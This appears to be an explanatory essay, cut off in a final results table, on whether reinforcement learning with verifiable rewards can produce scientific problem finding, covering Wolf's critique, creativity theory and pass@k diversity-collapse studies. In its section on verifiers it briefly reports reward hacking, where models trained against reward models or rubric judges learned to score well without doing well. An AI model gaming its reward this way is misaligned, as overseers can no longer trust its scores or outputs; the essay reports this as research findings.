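# Can reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks produce scientific creativity?

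## The argument that good test takers may not ask good questions

Reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, which researchers usually call RLVR ("reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards"), is a method of training language models. The model tries a problem many times, an automatic check accepts or rejects each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. AI companies use RLVR to make reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In 2026, reasoning models solved several famous open problems in mathematics.

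Scientists have to choose which questions to work on as well as answer them, and psychologists call this choosing problem finding. Critics of the current approach suspect that a model trained on set questions will become very good at tests but remain poor at problem finding. Others expect that a model that gets better at solving problems will also get better at finding them, or that developers will reward problem finding directly. The best-known version of the critics' case is a March 2025 blog post by Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face. Wolf wrote about exams and students and said very little about training algorithms, so whether his concern applies to RLVR depends on exactly what RLVR rewards.

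### What the training rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually complete recipe. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and trained it on questions in mathematics, coding and logic. One step of the training went like this:

1. The software took 32 questions, and the model wrote 16 answers to each, with some randomness so that the answers differed.
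2. A program checked every answer. In mathematics it compared the final result with the known one, and in programming it ran the code against prepared test cases. (A second, equally weighted reward went to answers that kept to the required layout.)
3. The software compared each answer's reward with the rewards of the other 15 answers to the same question.
4. It changed the model's parameters to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less so. Two brakes kept the change small: a cap on how far one update could shift an answer's probability, and a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model.

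Step 3 compares the answers by computing each one's "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is +3.9. If all are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

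DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps, producing more than five million answers. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This training included no worked solutions. The reward depended only on the outcome and the layout, so the model could reason in any way.

The formula compares answers to the same question with each other, so a dull question and a deep one have the same effect on the model if it gets both right equally often. The difficulty of the question does matter. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. They were told that developers want the model to succeed on at least 2 or 3% of its attempts at a task, and may drop the task once it succeeds on about 70%. Specialist start-ups,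 data vendors and the laboratories' own staff write the tasks, commonly at $200 to $2,000 apiece. So in the standard arrangement people choose the questions, and they choose ones that are checkable and of the right difficulty.

### Which tasks have a verifier

A verifier is a program that checks results. Math problems with definite answers have one, and so does code with good tests. Barber and Denain describe newer tasks set in copies of everyday software, where a grader compares the outcome with a reference. Examples include finding the cheapest two-bedroom listing on an imitation of Airbnb and building a pivot table in an imitation of Excel.

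In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei tries to identify what these tasks have in common. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is. Checking one takes seconds, and a computer can check many at once. The check tracks quality closely and allows solutions to be ranked. Wei predicts that AI will solve any solvable task with these properties. He also gives examples of tasks that lack them. Checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Many scientific hypotheses are also quick to propose and slow to test.

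The question "is this problem worth working on?" does poorly on most of Wei's criteria. Experts disagree about the answer, a verdict may take a decade, nobody can repeat that decade a thousand times in parallel, and the usual proxies, such as citations, are noisy. Ranking is perhaps the only criterion on which it does tolerably well, since researchers can often say which of two questions they would rather pursue.

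Developers have substitutes for a verifier. One is a reward model, trained on human preferences to score outputs. DeepSeek used reward models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second round of training, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which the model found ways to score well without doing well. Another substitute is a rubric, a written list of criteria that an LLM judge (a language model prompted to rate outputs) applies one by one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports an experiment with this method in which a second, stronger judge graded the same answers as the judge used in training. The two judges' scores drifted apart, which the researchers interpreted as reward hacking. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) compared answers in pairs and changed the criteria as training went on. With this approach, their model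 was still improving after 1,000 steps, while the usual methods stalled within a few hundred. They nevertheless describe open-ended domains as a continuing challenge.

Even a proper verifier makes mistakes, and training magnifies them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty verifiers, points out that training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, including wrong answers. A verifier for good questions would have to be very accurate before anyone could safely train hard against it.

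### Wolf's argument

Wolf, in *The Einstein AI model*, was answering Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who had suggested that AI might compress a century of discovery into five to ten years. Wolf's doubt came from experience. After a childhood of top marks, a leading French engineering school and admission to a doctorate at MIT, Wolf turned out to be, by this account, a mediocre researcher, who could foresee what examiners would ask but could not invent anything that was not already in a book. The essay is informal, but one can lay its argument out in steps:

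1. The hardest tests of AI models, such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, consist of questions whose answers somebody already knows.
2. The breakthroughs that account for most scientific progress come from new questions, often ones that contradict what the experts believe.
3. Skill at answering known questions does not bring skill at asking new ones, and may get in the way of it.
4. Models acquire the abilities that their developers measure and reward.

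Wolf concludes that present methods will produce "a country of yes-men on servers". He predicts this only "if we just continue on current trends", so other methods might avoid this outcome.

This mostly describes RLVR, where a training task usually has the form of an exam question with an answer key. But some tasks need no answer key. A proof checker, a program that goes through a formal proof line by line, can reward a proof of a statement that nobody has ever proved. A program that measures how good a solution is, such as how tightly it packs a set of shapes, can also reward a solution that nobody has found before. Step 1 is therefore too strong when applied to RLVR, because the answer can be new to everyone as long as someone has stated the question precisely.

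DeepSeek's own figures offer some support for step 4. The team tested a preliminary version of its model before and after a stage of RLVR training. Its AIME score rose from 59% to 74%. On ArenaHard, a test in which an LLM judge compares replies to ordinary users' requests, its score fell from 77.0 to 73.2. On AlpacaEval, a similar test, it rose a little, from 50.1 to 55.8. The model therefore improved mainly on problems with checkable answers. However, ArenaHard and AlpacaEval measure how pleasing a model's replies are, which is very different from how original its questions are.

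Step 3 matters most to the argument and has the least support. A student who spends years guessing what examiners want gives up time that could have gone to idle curiosity, but it isn't obvious that a model faces the same trade-off. *AI is more likely to create a generation of 'yes-men on servers'* (Nolan, 2025) reports a further reason that Wolf gave the journalist Beatrice Nolan, which is that models try to predict the most likely thing, when people want the most interesting one from discovery or art. This fairly describes a model that has only learned to continue text, but it fits RLVR badly. In the worked example above, a single right answer out of 16 got more than twice the push that each right answer got when there were four, so the training can favour an approach that the model found improbable, though in its standard form it cannot favour an improbable question.

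### Move 37

The usual reply to Wolf is the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, and AlphaGo calculated that a human would have chosen it about once in ten thousand times. The move was certainly original. AlphaGo had learned partly by playing against itself, with winning or losing as the only reward, which makes it an early case of reinforcement learning with a perfect verifier.

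Wolf calls AlphaGo's move 37 a straight-A student's answer to a question posed by the rules of Go, and says an Einstein-level breakthrough would be to invent Go itself. In the same postscript, Wolf predicts that AI will soon produce a mathematical proof more elegant than the best human ones, but says this would not be an Einstein-level breakthrough either.

This reply makes the position hard to refute by any amount of problem solving, and the mathematical successes of 2026 do not count against it. But it also sets a very high bar. By the same standard, Andrew Wiles gave a straight-A answer to a seventeenth-century question when he proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, and most good scientists never invent anything like Go. To judge whether a model could be a useful colleague, it would be enough to ask whether it can come up with the kind of question that makes a good doctoral thesis.

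### The historical examples

Wolf lists great scientists who struggled as students, and correctly notes that Einstein failed his first attempt at the entrance examination of the ETH, the technical university in Zurich. *ETH Entrance Examination and Aargau Kantonsschule*, an editorial note in Einstein's collected papers, explains that he was two years below the normal age of admission and had no school-leaving certificate, so he needed special permission to sit the examination. The continuation of the note attributes the failure, apparently, to the general part, which covered subjects like literature and political history. He must have done well in the scientific part, because the physics professor Heinrich Weber invited him to attend lectures anyway. A year later, he had the best written average in his class in the leaving examinations at a Swiss school. In the ETH's intermediate examinations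 of 1898, he came first of the five candidates in his section, with 5.7 out of 6.

Einstein's student years give Wolf some support too. The American Institute of Physics' *The Formative Years II* (1996) says that Einstein decided at university that he could not become an outstanding student. He worked in the library or the laboratory while his friend Marcel Grossmann took notes at the mathematics lectures and shared them before examinations. So Einstein was a very good test taker who did not care much for being taught. His case does not support the idea that being good at exams hinders discovery. A longer list of geniuses who struggled at school would not support it either, unless somebody also counted the geniuses who did well there.

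Wolf sees special relativity as an example of the courage to assume, against common sense, that light has the same speed for every observer. But the historian of science John Norton writes in *Einstein for Everyone* that the work took seven years or more by Einstein's own reckoning. Einstein's 1905 paper, "On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies", opens with a familiar experiment on a magnet and a conductor, as Norton notes in *Einstein's Special Theory of Relativity*. The theory of the day explained the resulting current differently depending on which of the two moved, although the current was the same. Physicists had also repeatedly failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Einstein tried the theory that a moving lamp adds its speed to that of its light, then gave it up. He arrived at his bold axiom after a long struggle with difficulties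 that other physicists knew well.

Wolf gets the dates wrong in his third example, CRISPR. He writes that biologists had regarded it as a bacterial immune system since the 1980s, and that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier saw its use for gene editing 25 years after its discovery. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues in Osaka reported repeated sequences in the DNA of a gut bacterium, but did not know what they were for. Biologists first proposed an immune function in 2005, and Rodolphe Barrangou, Philippe Horvath and colleagues demonstrated it in 2007. Doudna and Charpentier published their programmable DNA-cutting tool five years later, in 2012. By then gene editing was an established goal, and laboratories were pursuing it with clumsier tools.

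Relativity and CRISPR suggest a general objection. Many breakthroughs answered questions that the field already recognised. The structure of DNA is another example, since several groups were racing to find it. A machine that is very good at answering recognised questions might therefore produce a large share of the breakthroughs.

The best reply is that people often solve a known problem only after someone asks a different question. Hendrik Lorentz worked on the same puzzles as Einstein but tried to solve them while keeping the ether. A few weeks before finishing his 1905 paper, Einstein realised that two observers in relative motion can disagree about whether distant events happen at the same time, a possibility Lorentz had not asked about. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also depended on a different question. In the 1950s Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura developed a conjecture about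 elliptic curves that had no apparent connection to the theorem. In the 1980s Gerhard Frey suggested that the conjecture would imply the theorem, Kenneth Ribet proved that it did, and Wiles then proved enough of the conjecture. Einstein and the physicist Leopold Infeld later wrote that "the formulation of a problem is often more essential than its solution".

I think the reply answers the objection, but it also weakens Wolf's argument. If new questions turn up while solving old ones, then problem solving and problem finding are not separate activities, and a system that rewards only solutions may indirectly reward the useful questions asked on the way. For example, a model trying to prove a theorem has to decide which intermediate statement to attempt. We need experiments to find out whether it gets good at that, and whether the skill survives when nobody supplies the theorem.

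### Problem finding and Boden's three kinds of creativity

The psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi tried to observe problem finding directly in a study described in *The Creative Vision* (1976). They put 27 objects on a table at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago and asked 31 students, one at a time, to pick some, arrange them and draw a still life. Each student had to decide what the drawing should be about. The researchers noted how many objects a student handled, how closely the student examined them, how unusual the choices were and how long the composition stayed open to change. Experts then rated the drawings without knowing these scores. Students who had explored more got higher marks for originality, but exploration was only weakly linked to craftsmanship. Some years later, the students who had explored more had on the whole done better as artists.

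This study is better evidence for Wolf's third step than the anecdotes about schooldays, because it measures skill and problem finding separately and finds that they don't always go together. But it is a single small study of artists who had all earned places at a selective school, so we can't learn from it whether people without much skill find good problems.

The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden divided creativity differently, into three kinds, and most of the recent literature on AI uses her division. *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, by Franceschelli and Musolesi, summarises it. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing "conceptual space", the rules and habits that define what is possible in a domain. Transformational creativity changes the space, so that people can think what they could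 not think before. Move 37 was exploratory, and Einstein's point about simultaneity was transformational. Turning a bacterial defence into an editing tool looks combinational to me. So does discovering links between separate fields, which Wolf names as the mathematical counterpart of inventing Go. Wolf's examples of paradigm shifts therefore do not all belong to one kind.

Problem finding can involve any of Boden's types of creativity, not only the transformational type. A chemist who asks whether a known reaction would work with a cheaper metal has found a problem without transforming the field. A model could ask many questions of this kind even if it were unable to transform a field.

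Franceschelli and Musolesi argue that current AI agents can be combinational and exploratory but cannot approach transformational creativity. An agent chooses its next action by predicting a likely continuation, so it stays within the range of ideas its training text made possible. Letting agents write their own tools doesn't help, because the same predictor writes the tools. They classify the derivation of a new formula in theoretical physics by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as extending a pattern, which is close to what Wolf calls filling gaps in what humans already know. But they make an exception for models that later training has pushed away from the human pattern, and RLVR does this, at least for answers. How far it does so is an empirical question, and they concede that testing for transformational creativity may be impossible.

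The creativity researcher Mark Runco argues that AI has only "pseudo-creativity" because it lacks, among other things, problem finding and any motivation of its own. Budd and Scarfe (2026) discuss this view in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated* and reply that a jet flies by quite different means from an albatross, yet nobody calls that pseudo-flying. Their reply seems right for science, where a good question is equally useful whatever prompted it.

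### Three claims

People who agree with Wolf often hold different views, and evidence against one of them may leave the others standing.

- *Impossibility*: training of this kind cannot produce problem finding. Franceschelli and Musolesi come near to this claim, though only for transformational creativity. One clear counterexample would refute it.
- *Default*: training of this kind does not produce problem finding unless developers do something extra. Wolf holds this, and so does the van der Schaar Lab's *Creativity in Machine Learning*, a research group's summary of its white paper, which traces the lack of transformational creativity to training objectives and suggests remedies. A single success does not settle it. One needs to compare models before and after the training, or look at what they do when nobody hands them a question.
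- *Trainability*: developers can turn problem finding itself into a rewarded task. To show this, somebody has to build a check for good questions and then show that a model trained on it asks better ones by some other standard, because a rising score on the check could be reward hacking.

The default claim and the trainability claim can both be true, and a reader who accepts both will see Wolf's essay as a list of things to build. The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley would object to the whole project, arguing that a fixed objective, even that of being interesting, tends to steer a search away from the strange intermediate steps that discoveries need.

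### Four signs of problem finding

Nobody can look inside a system and see whether it has found a problem, so the evidence has to come from what the system does and what happens afterwards.

What a result shows about a model depends partly on who chose the question. If a mathematician supplied the conjecture, a proof is evidence about the model's ability to solve problems. Franceschelli and Musolesi observe that the originality of a model's output depends strongly on the originality of the prompt, so a request for "something interesting about graphs" leaves far more of the choice to the model than a request to bound one particular quantity.

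Another sign of a good question is that other people, or other programs, take it up and produce results that depend on it. This sign is the most convincing but the slowest to appear, and fame can distort it, because a proposal from a famous laboratory will attract followers that the same proposal from an unknown student would not. Wolf suggests testing a model on a discovery made after its training data ends, which would shorten the wait.

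Variety is much quicker to measure. Researchers can ask a system for a hundred proposals and measure how much they differ from each other and from published work. A system that keeps returning to the same few ideas has probably learned a formula for sounding original. But random noise would also score very highly on this test, so variety is evidence of creativity only when there is also some sign of quality.

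The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Budd and Scarfe quote, thinks that creativity requires the ability to judge what one has created. If a program generates ten thousand conjectures and a mathematician spends a month picking out the one that matters, the mathematician did the problem finding.

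## Experiments on whether this training narrows what a model can produce

RLVR makes some of a model's answers more likely, so it must make others less likely. This does no harm if those others are all mistakes. But they may include unusual approaches that seldom work, and one of those may be the only way to solve a very hard problem. Researchers call the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few patterns diversity collapse, and since 2025 they have disagreed about how much of it RLVR causes. Nearly all their experiments use problems that people have set, so they give only indirect evidence about problem finding. They are still relevant because a model that has lost its unusual answers is unlikely to be good at coming up with unusual questions.

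### Pass@k

Most of the dispute concerns a measure called pass@k. It is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the problem's pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is the model's ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a base model succeeds on 5% of its attempts at 80% of the problems in a test and never solves the rest. After training, it succeeds on 90% of its attempts at 60% of the problems and never solves the others. If a problem counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, the trained model scores 54% with one attempt per problem and the base model scores 4%. With 100 attempts per problem, the trained model scores 60% and the base model about 80%. The base model moves ahead at 28 attempts per problem.

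Someone who asks a chatbot a question once should prefer the trained model, but a laboratory working on an open problem with a proof checker should prefer the base model, because it can make thousands of attempts and needs only one to succeed.

Researchers can't observe p directly, so they have the model write, say, 256 answers and calculate the chance that k of them, picked at random, include a correct one. If exactly one of the 256 is right, the problem's pass@128 is 50%. When k is large, a model can also score well by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one.

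### Evidence that the base model can solve more

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. In mathematics they mainly used open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and trained versions that other groups had released. They tested these on six problem sets, and ran similar tests in programming and in mathematics with pictures. The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128.

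The team also trained a 7-billion-parameter model itself, on 2,000 olympiad-level problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, with eight attempts per problem. It tested the model on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier set that the training had not drawn on. The scores are percentages:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
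|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain on Omni-MATH came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came afterwards. The choice of algorithm made little difference: six training algorithms produced pass@256 scores between 67.0 and 69.7 on the same problems, and three of them at least matched the base model's 69.1. Short RLVR training therefore left the range of problems the model could solve about the same, while longer training narrowed it.

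The trained models also solved few problems that their base models did not. One base model found a right answer at least once for 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME. Its trained version did so for 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of these. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues also calculated how probable the trained model's solutions were according to the base model, and found that the base model already tended to write solutions of that kind. They concluded that RLVR helps a model more quickly find solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ones.

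To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. Of 25 such problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had at least one valid argument for 24, and the trained model for 23. On a version of the AIME without easily guessed problems, the base model had one for five of six problems and the trained model for four. These samples are small, but the programming tests showed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

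The team raised the randomness of the trained model's outputs until they were as varied, word by word, as the base model's. The trained model still did worse than the base model at large k, so reduced randomness did not fully explain the gap. The team also tested a model trained by distillation, which means copying a stronger model's worked solutions. Its pass@k was well above the base model's for every k, so the 7-billion-parameter model could learn to solve more problems than it did with RLVR.

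This makes language models look very different from AlphaGo, which improved a great deal through reinforcement learning and came up with move 37. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the search space. A language model can produce so many texts that it would almost never find a correct solution by trying them at random. It has to start from patterns it learned in pretraining, which then determine what it tries. When it departs from them, it usually writes nonsense, which the verifier rejects.

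### Replies to Yue and colleagues

ProRL (2025), the best-known reply, trained a model for longer than usual and on more varied tasks, and concluded that the model had learned to solve problems its base model could not. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the field, contrasts this conclusion with a proof by Davis and Recht that algorithms of this family can make no progress if the base model never produces a right answer. The two are compatible because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so in theory the proof's condition rarely holds. The practical question is how rare a solution can be before training misses it.

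ProRL seems to conflict with the table above, in which each additional stretch of training left the model unable to solve some problems it had solved before. The variety of tasks in ProRL may explain the difference. Qwen2.5's pretraining data probably included a great deal of competition mathematics, so the model had little left to discover when Yue and colleagues trained it on 2,000 more problems of that kind. Training on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle leaves more to discover.

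Work published in 2026 mostly accepts Yue and colleagues' measurements but disputes what they mean. In the most informative study, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes, with eight attempts per problem. They argue that once the model solves a problem about one time in eight, further training on it cannot meaningfully raise its pass@256, because the chance of failing 256 times in a row is already about one in 10^15. Yet further training still increases the probability of the solutions the model already produces most often, and this affects other problems too, because the same parameters handle all of them.

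By the end of standard training, 64% of the training effort went to problems that the model already solved at least seven times out of eight. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training set, the model's chance of solving a problem from two harder tests in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, but its chance of solving one at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

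Yuan and colleagues then looked at the problems that the base model had failed 256 times out of 256. Some became solvable early in training, but over time the model lost the ability to solve more problems than it gained. Some of the gains could be luck, since a problem that the base model solves once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of going unsolved in any 256 attempts. More convincing evidence came from a second experiment, in which they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 on the harder tests rose above the base model's. Training only on problems that the model had already solved tended to lower it.

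Under GRPO, the algorithm that DeepSeek used, a group of answers that are all wrong has no effect on the model. Yuan and colleagues instead gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without comparing it with the rest of the group, so even a group with no correct answers moved the model away from the approaches it had tried. Their proposed remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, estimates how much each problem could still add to pass@k and skips those that could add almost nothing. On OlympiadBench, plain reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 from the base model's 78.5% to 68.7%, while the gated version kept it at 78.5%. On the 2025 AIME, GRPO lowered pass@256 from 53.3% to 46.7%, while gating raised it to 63.3%. That test has only 30 problems, so the scores correspond to 16, 14 and 19 solved. On OlympiadBench, the gated version was slightly less accurate than GRPO on the first attempt, at 37.1% against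 39.6%.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) argues that a model mainly loses the ability to solve problems it rarely solved before training. If it solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a group of eight attempts contains no success 92% of the time, so the model usually learns nothing from that problem. Training on other problems keeps changing its parameters, and it may lose the rare solution before it is rewarded for it. In Zhou's experiment, the losses fell mainly on such problems, and holding the model close to its original behaviour on them raised pass@256 from 69.1% to 73.0%. The arithmetic is correct, but the data should be treated with caution. Zhou's first ordinary training run has exactly the same four headline scores as the 150-step row in the table above, although Zhou reports 1,000 steps. The paper also counts 654 lost problems in the rarely solved group but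 only 201 among all problems, which cannot both be right unless the counts use different scales.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find the problems at the edge of a model's ability. They gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these, followed this with ordinary RLVR, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models and three tests, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points on average, while RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5. This shows that a few dozen examples can substantially increase the range of problems a model can solve. But the new ideas came from the teacher, as in distillation, and no teacher has worked solutions to open scientific problems.

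*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of RLVR, arguing that a model gains new abilities by getting better at small steps and then chaining them. If a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole proof about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds more than once in three. The paper counts this as a new ability because the base model would in practice hardly ever have produced the whole chain. In Boden's terms, it would be combinational creativity. By contrast, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed what a model wrote without reshaping its internal representation of arithmetic errors. That finding covers only one kind of mistake and leaves open whether the model combines its skills in new ways.

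These results suggest that RLVR can take a model beyond its starting point, but that long training with the standard recipe on a narrow set of problems makes a model lose more rare solutions than it gains. The models tested had at most 32 billion parameters and were far behind the leading models of 2026, whose developers train them on many more kinds of task. Nobody has published a comparable before-and-after test of one of those leading models.

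### Different ways of being right

Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve, regardless of method. A model that proves every theorem with the same method can score as well as one that uses five. But a second method is often useful, because it may work on a related problem where the first fails.

Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, give a mathematical account of how training reduces the number of methods a model uses. They treat a model as a set of probabilities, one for each possible solution, and work out how these change during training. Their first result is that an idealised version of GRPO, with no sampling noise, amplifies whichever correct solution is already more common. For example, suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and fails otherwise. Both methods earn the same reward,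 but the model uses A three times as often, so A is reinforced three times as often. If each solution has a single adjustable score, A's lead over B keeps growing, even though B is also correct. Training a model on its own correct answers has the same effect. DPO, another common training method, learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and instead pulls the ratio between A and B back towards that of a reference model.

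The standard tools against collapse are an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over many outputs, and a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy, like the one DeepSeek used. Luyten and van der Schaar show that these can slow the collapse or keep the model close to the earlier copy, but that neither rewards solutions that differ in substance. They add a "creativity kernel", a term that depends on how solutions relate to one another, and prove that under mild conditions training then settles in a single stable state with several kinds of solution. Their result guarantees variety among correct solutions, but whether any of them is new to science depends on what the model could already write.

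*Rewarding the Rare* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea. In the paper's example, two solutions to x² − 5x + 6 = 0 both use the quadratic formula and differ only in how much working they show. A measure that compares words would count them as different, even though the method is the same. Factoring the expression into (x − 2)(x − 3) is a different method. To tell such cases apart, Hu and colleagues have an LLM judge, a larger model from the same family, sort the eight attempts at each problem into groups by overall strategy. They then divide each attempt's advantage by its group's size raised to a power between 0 and 1, which sets how strong the effect is.

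Suppose six of the eight attempts use the quadratic formula, and three of these are right. Another attempt factors the expression correctly, and the last makes a mistake completing the square. Half the answers are right, so ordinary GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. With the full division, each right answer by the quadratic formula gets +1/6, while the one by factoring keeps its +1. The method's formula, as printed, also applies to wrong answers, so each wrong answer by the quadratic formula gets −1/6, while the failed attempt to complete the square keeps its −1. The method therefore rewards an unusual success more than a common one, but it also punishes an unusual failure more, which might discourage the model from trying unfamiliar approaches to very hard problems.

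The results were modest but fairly consistent. The team summarised each model by the average height of its pass@k curve. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems, with k up to 256, the average was 0.302 before training, 0.273 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.335 after the new method. On the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the model scored 0.291 both before training and after the new method, but 0.273 after ordinary training. On medical cases, all three scores were within 0.01 of each other. With a newer 8-billion-parameter model, the new method narrowly beat two other techniques meant to preserve exploration.

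Hu and colleagues also checked whether the model used more solution methods. For 20 hard AIME problems, they collected human solutions, usually three to five per problem, reduced them to distinct methods, and counted how many of these appeared among a model's correct answers in 32 attempts. The model trained with the new training method covered more than the untrained model on four problems and the same number on 16. On a geometry problem, it found all five human methods, while the untrained model found two. The comparison leaves out a model trained with ordinary RLVR and counts only methods that humans had already written down. It therefore shows that the new training method can bring back known approaches, but not whether it can produce new ones.

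### Rewarding research ideas

A model does something closer to science when it proposes what to try. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes a research idea in plain language, another turns it into code, and a cluster of computers runs the experiment. One goal was to improve GRPO itself, measured by how well a small model did at mathematics after a fixed amount of training. The other was to improve the training of nanoGPT, a small language model, measured by how well it predicted text. The experiment's result served as the reward, which made ideas in these two areas verifiable.

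The team then used this reward to train Qwen3-30B, an open model, to write ideas. It gave the model a single prompt for each goal and asked for 256 ideas at a time on the first goal and 128 on the second. An idea that failed to run scored zero. The average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds for the GRPO goal, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds for nanoGPT. The best reward in each round fluctuated without improving. Even after training, the average idea for improving GRPO scored below unmodified GRPO, which scored 0.480, because the ideas that failed to run pulled the average down. This suggests that much of the rise came from learning to propose ideas that would run.

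The ideas also became much less varied. At the start, 51 of the 128 nanoGPT ideas were versions of two common suggestions: swapping one standard way of normalising the network's signals for another, and averaging the model's parameters over time. By the last round, 119 of the 128 were. The model's reasoning also became shorter. Ideas from longer reasoning crashed more often, probably because they were more complicated, so the reward favoured short reasoning and simple ideas.

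Any training that maximises the average reward encourages this narrowing. Suppose a safe idea always scores 0.5, while a bold one scores 0.9 one time in 20 and otherwise crashes and scores 0. The bold idea averages 0.045, so the training eliminates it. But a laboratory that ran 128 bold ideas would have a 99.9% chance of getting at least one score of 0.9, which is what it wants. RLVR can narrow a model's methods in mathematics and still leave it with right answers, but narrowing its research ideas removes the bold ones that researchers want.

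Si and colleagues tried three remedies: showing the model ideas from earlier rounds, giving a bonus for longer reasoning, and subtracting points for ideas that resembled one another. They stopped each attempt early after seeing no clear gains in the first rounds, so these remedies remain largely untested. An evolutionary search that left the models' parameters unchanged worked much better. In this search, a model received the results of earlier ideas and had to write both improved versions of the good ones and completely different ideas. With Claude and GPT-5 models, this raised accuracy on the first goal from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% of the best student in a Stanford course with the same task. On nanoGPT, it cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though human enthusiasts had reduced it to 2.1.

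The comparison between search and training is unfair because the search used much stronger models. The experiment does show that a verifier for research ideas is not enough alone, at least when a model is trained repeatedly on one question and rewarded for its average score. This doesn't necessarily mean that reasoning models in everyday use produce a narrow range of ideas, since in one comparison their hypotheses were as diverse as those of scientists. People chose the goal in both parts of the experiment. Training a model to choose goals would require other rewards, such as rewards for writing problems.

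### Whether the gains carry over to open-ended requests

Most scientific judgement concerns matters that no program can check, so it would help if training on checkable problems also made models better at other tasks. DeepSeek's figures on this were mixed, and they came from a pipeline with several kinds of training. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm and settings. They varied the source of the prompts (competition mathematics, questions from many subjects, or ordinary chat requests) and the reward (a verifier or a reward model).

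They then measured mathematics on MATH500 and open-ended replies on AlpacaEval, with an LLM judge and a score that corrects for length. These were some of the results, in percentages:

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (base model) | none | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| mathematics | verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| mathematics | reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| many subjects | verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 |
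| many subjects | reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| chat | reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

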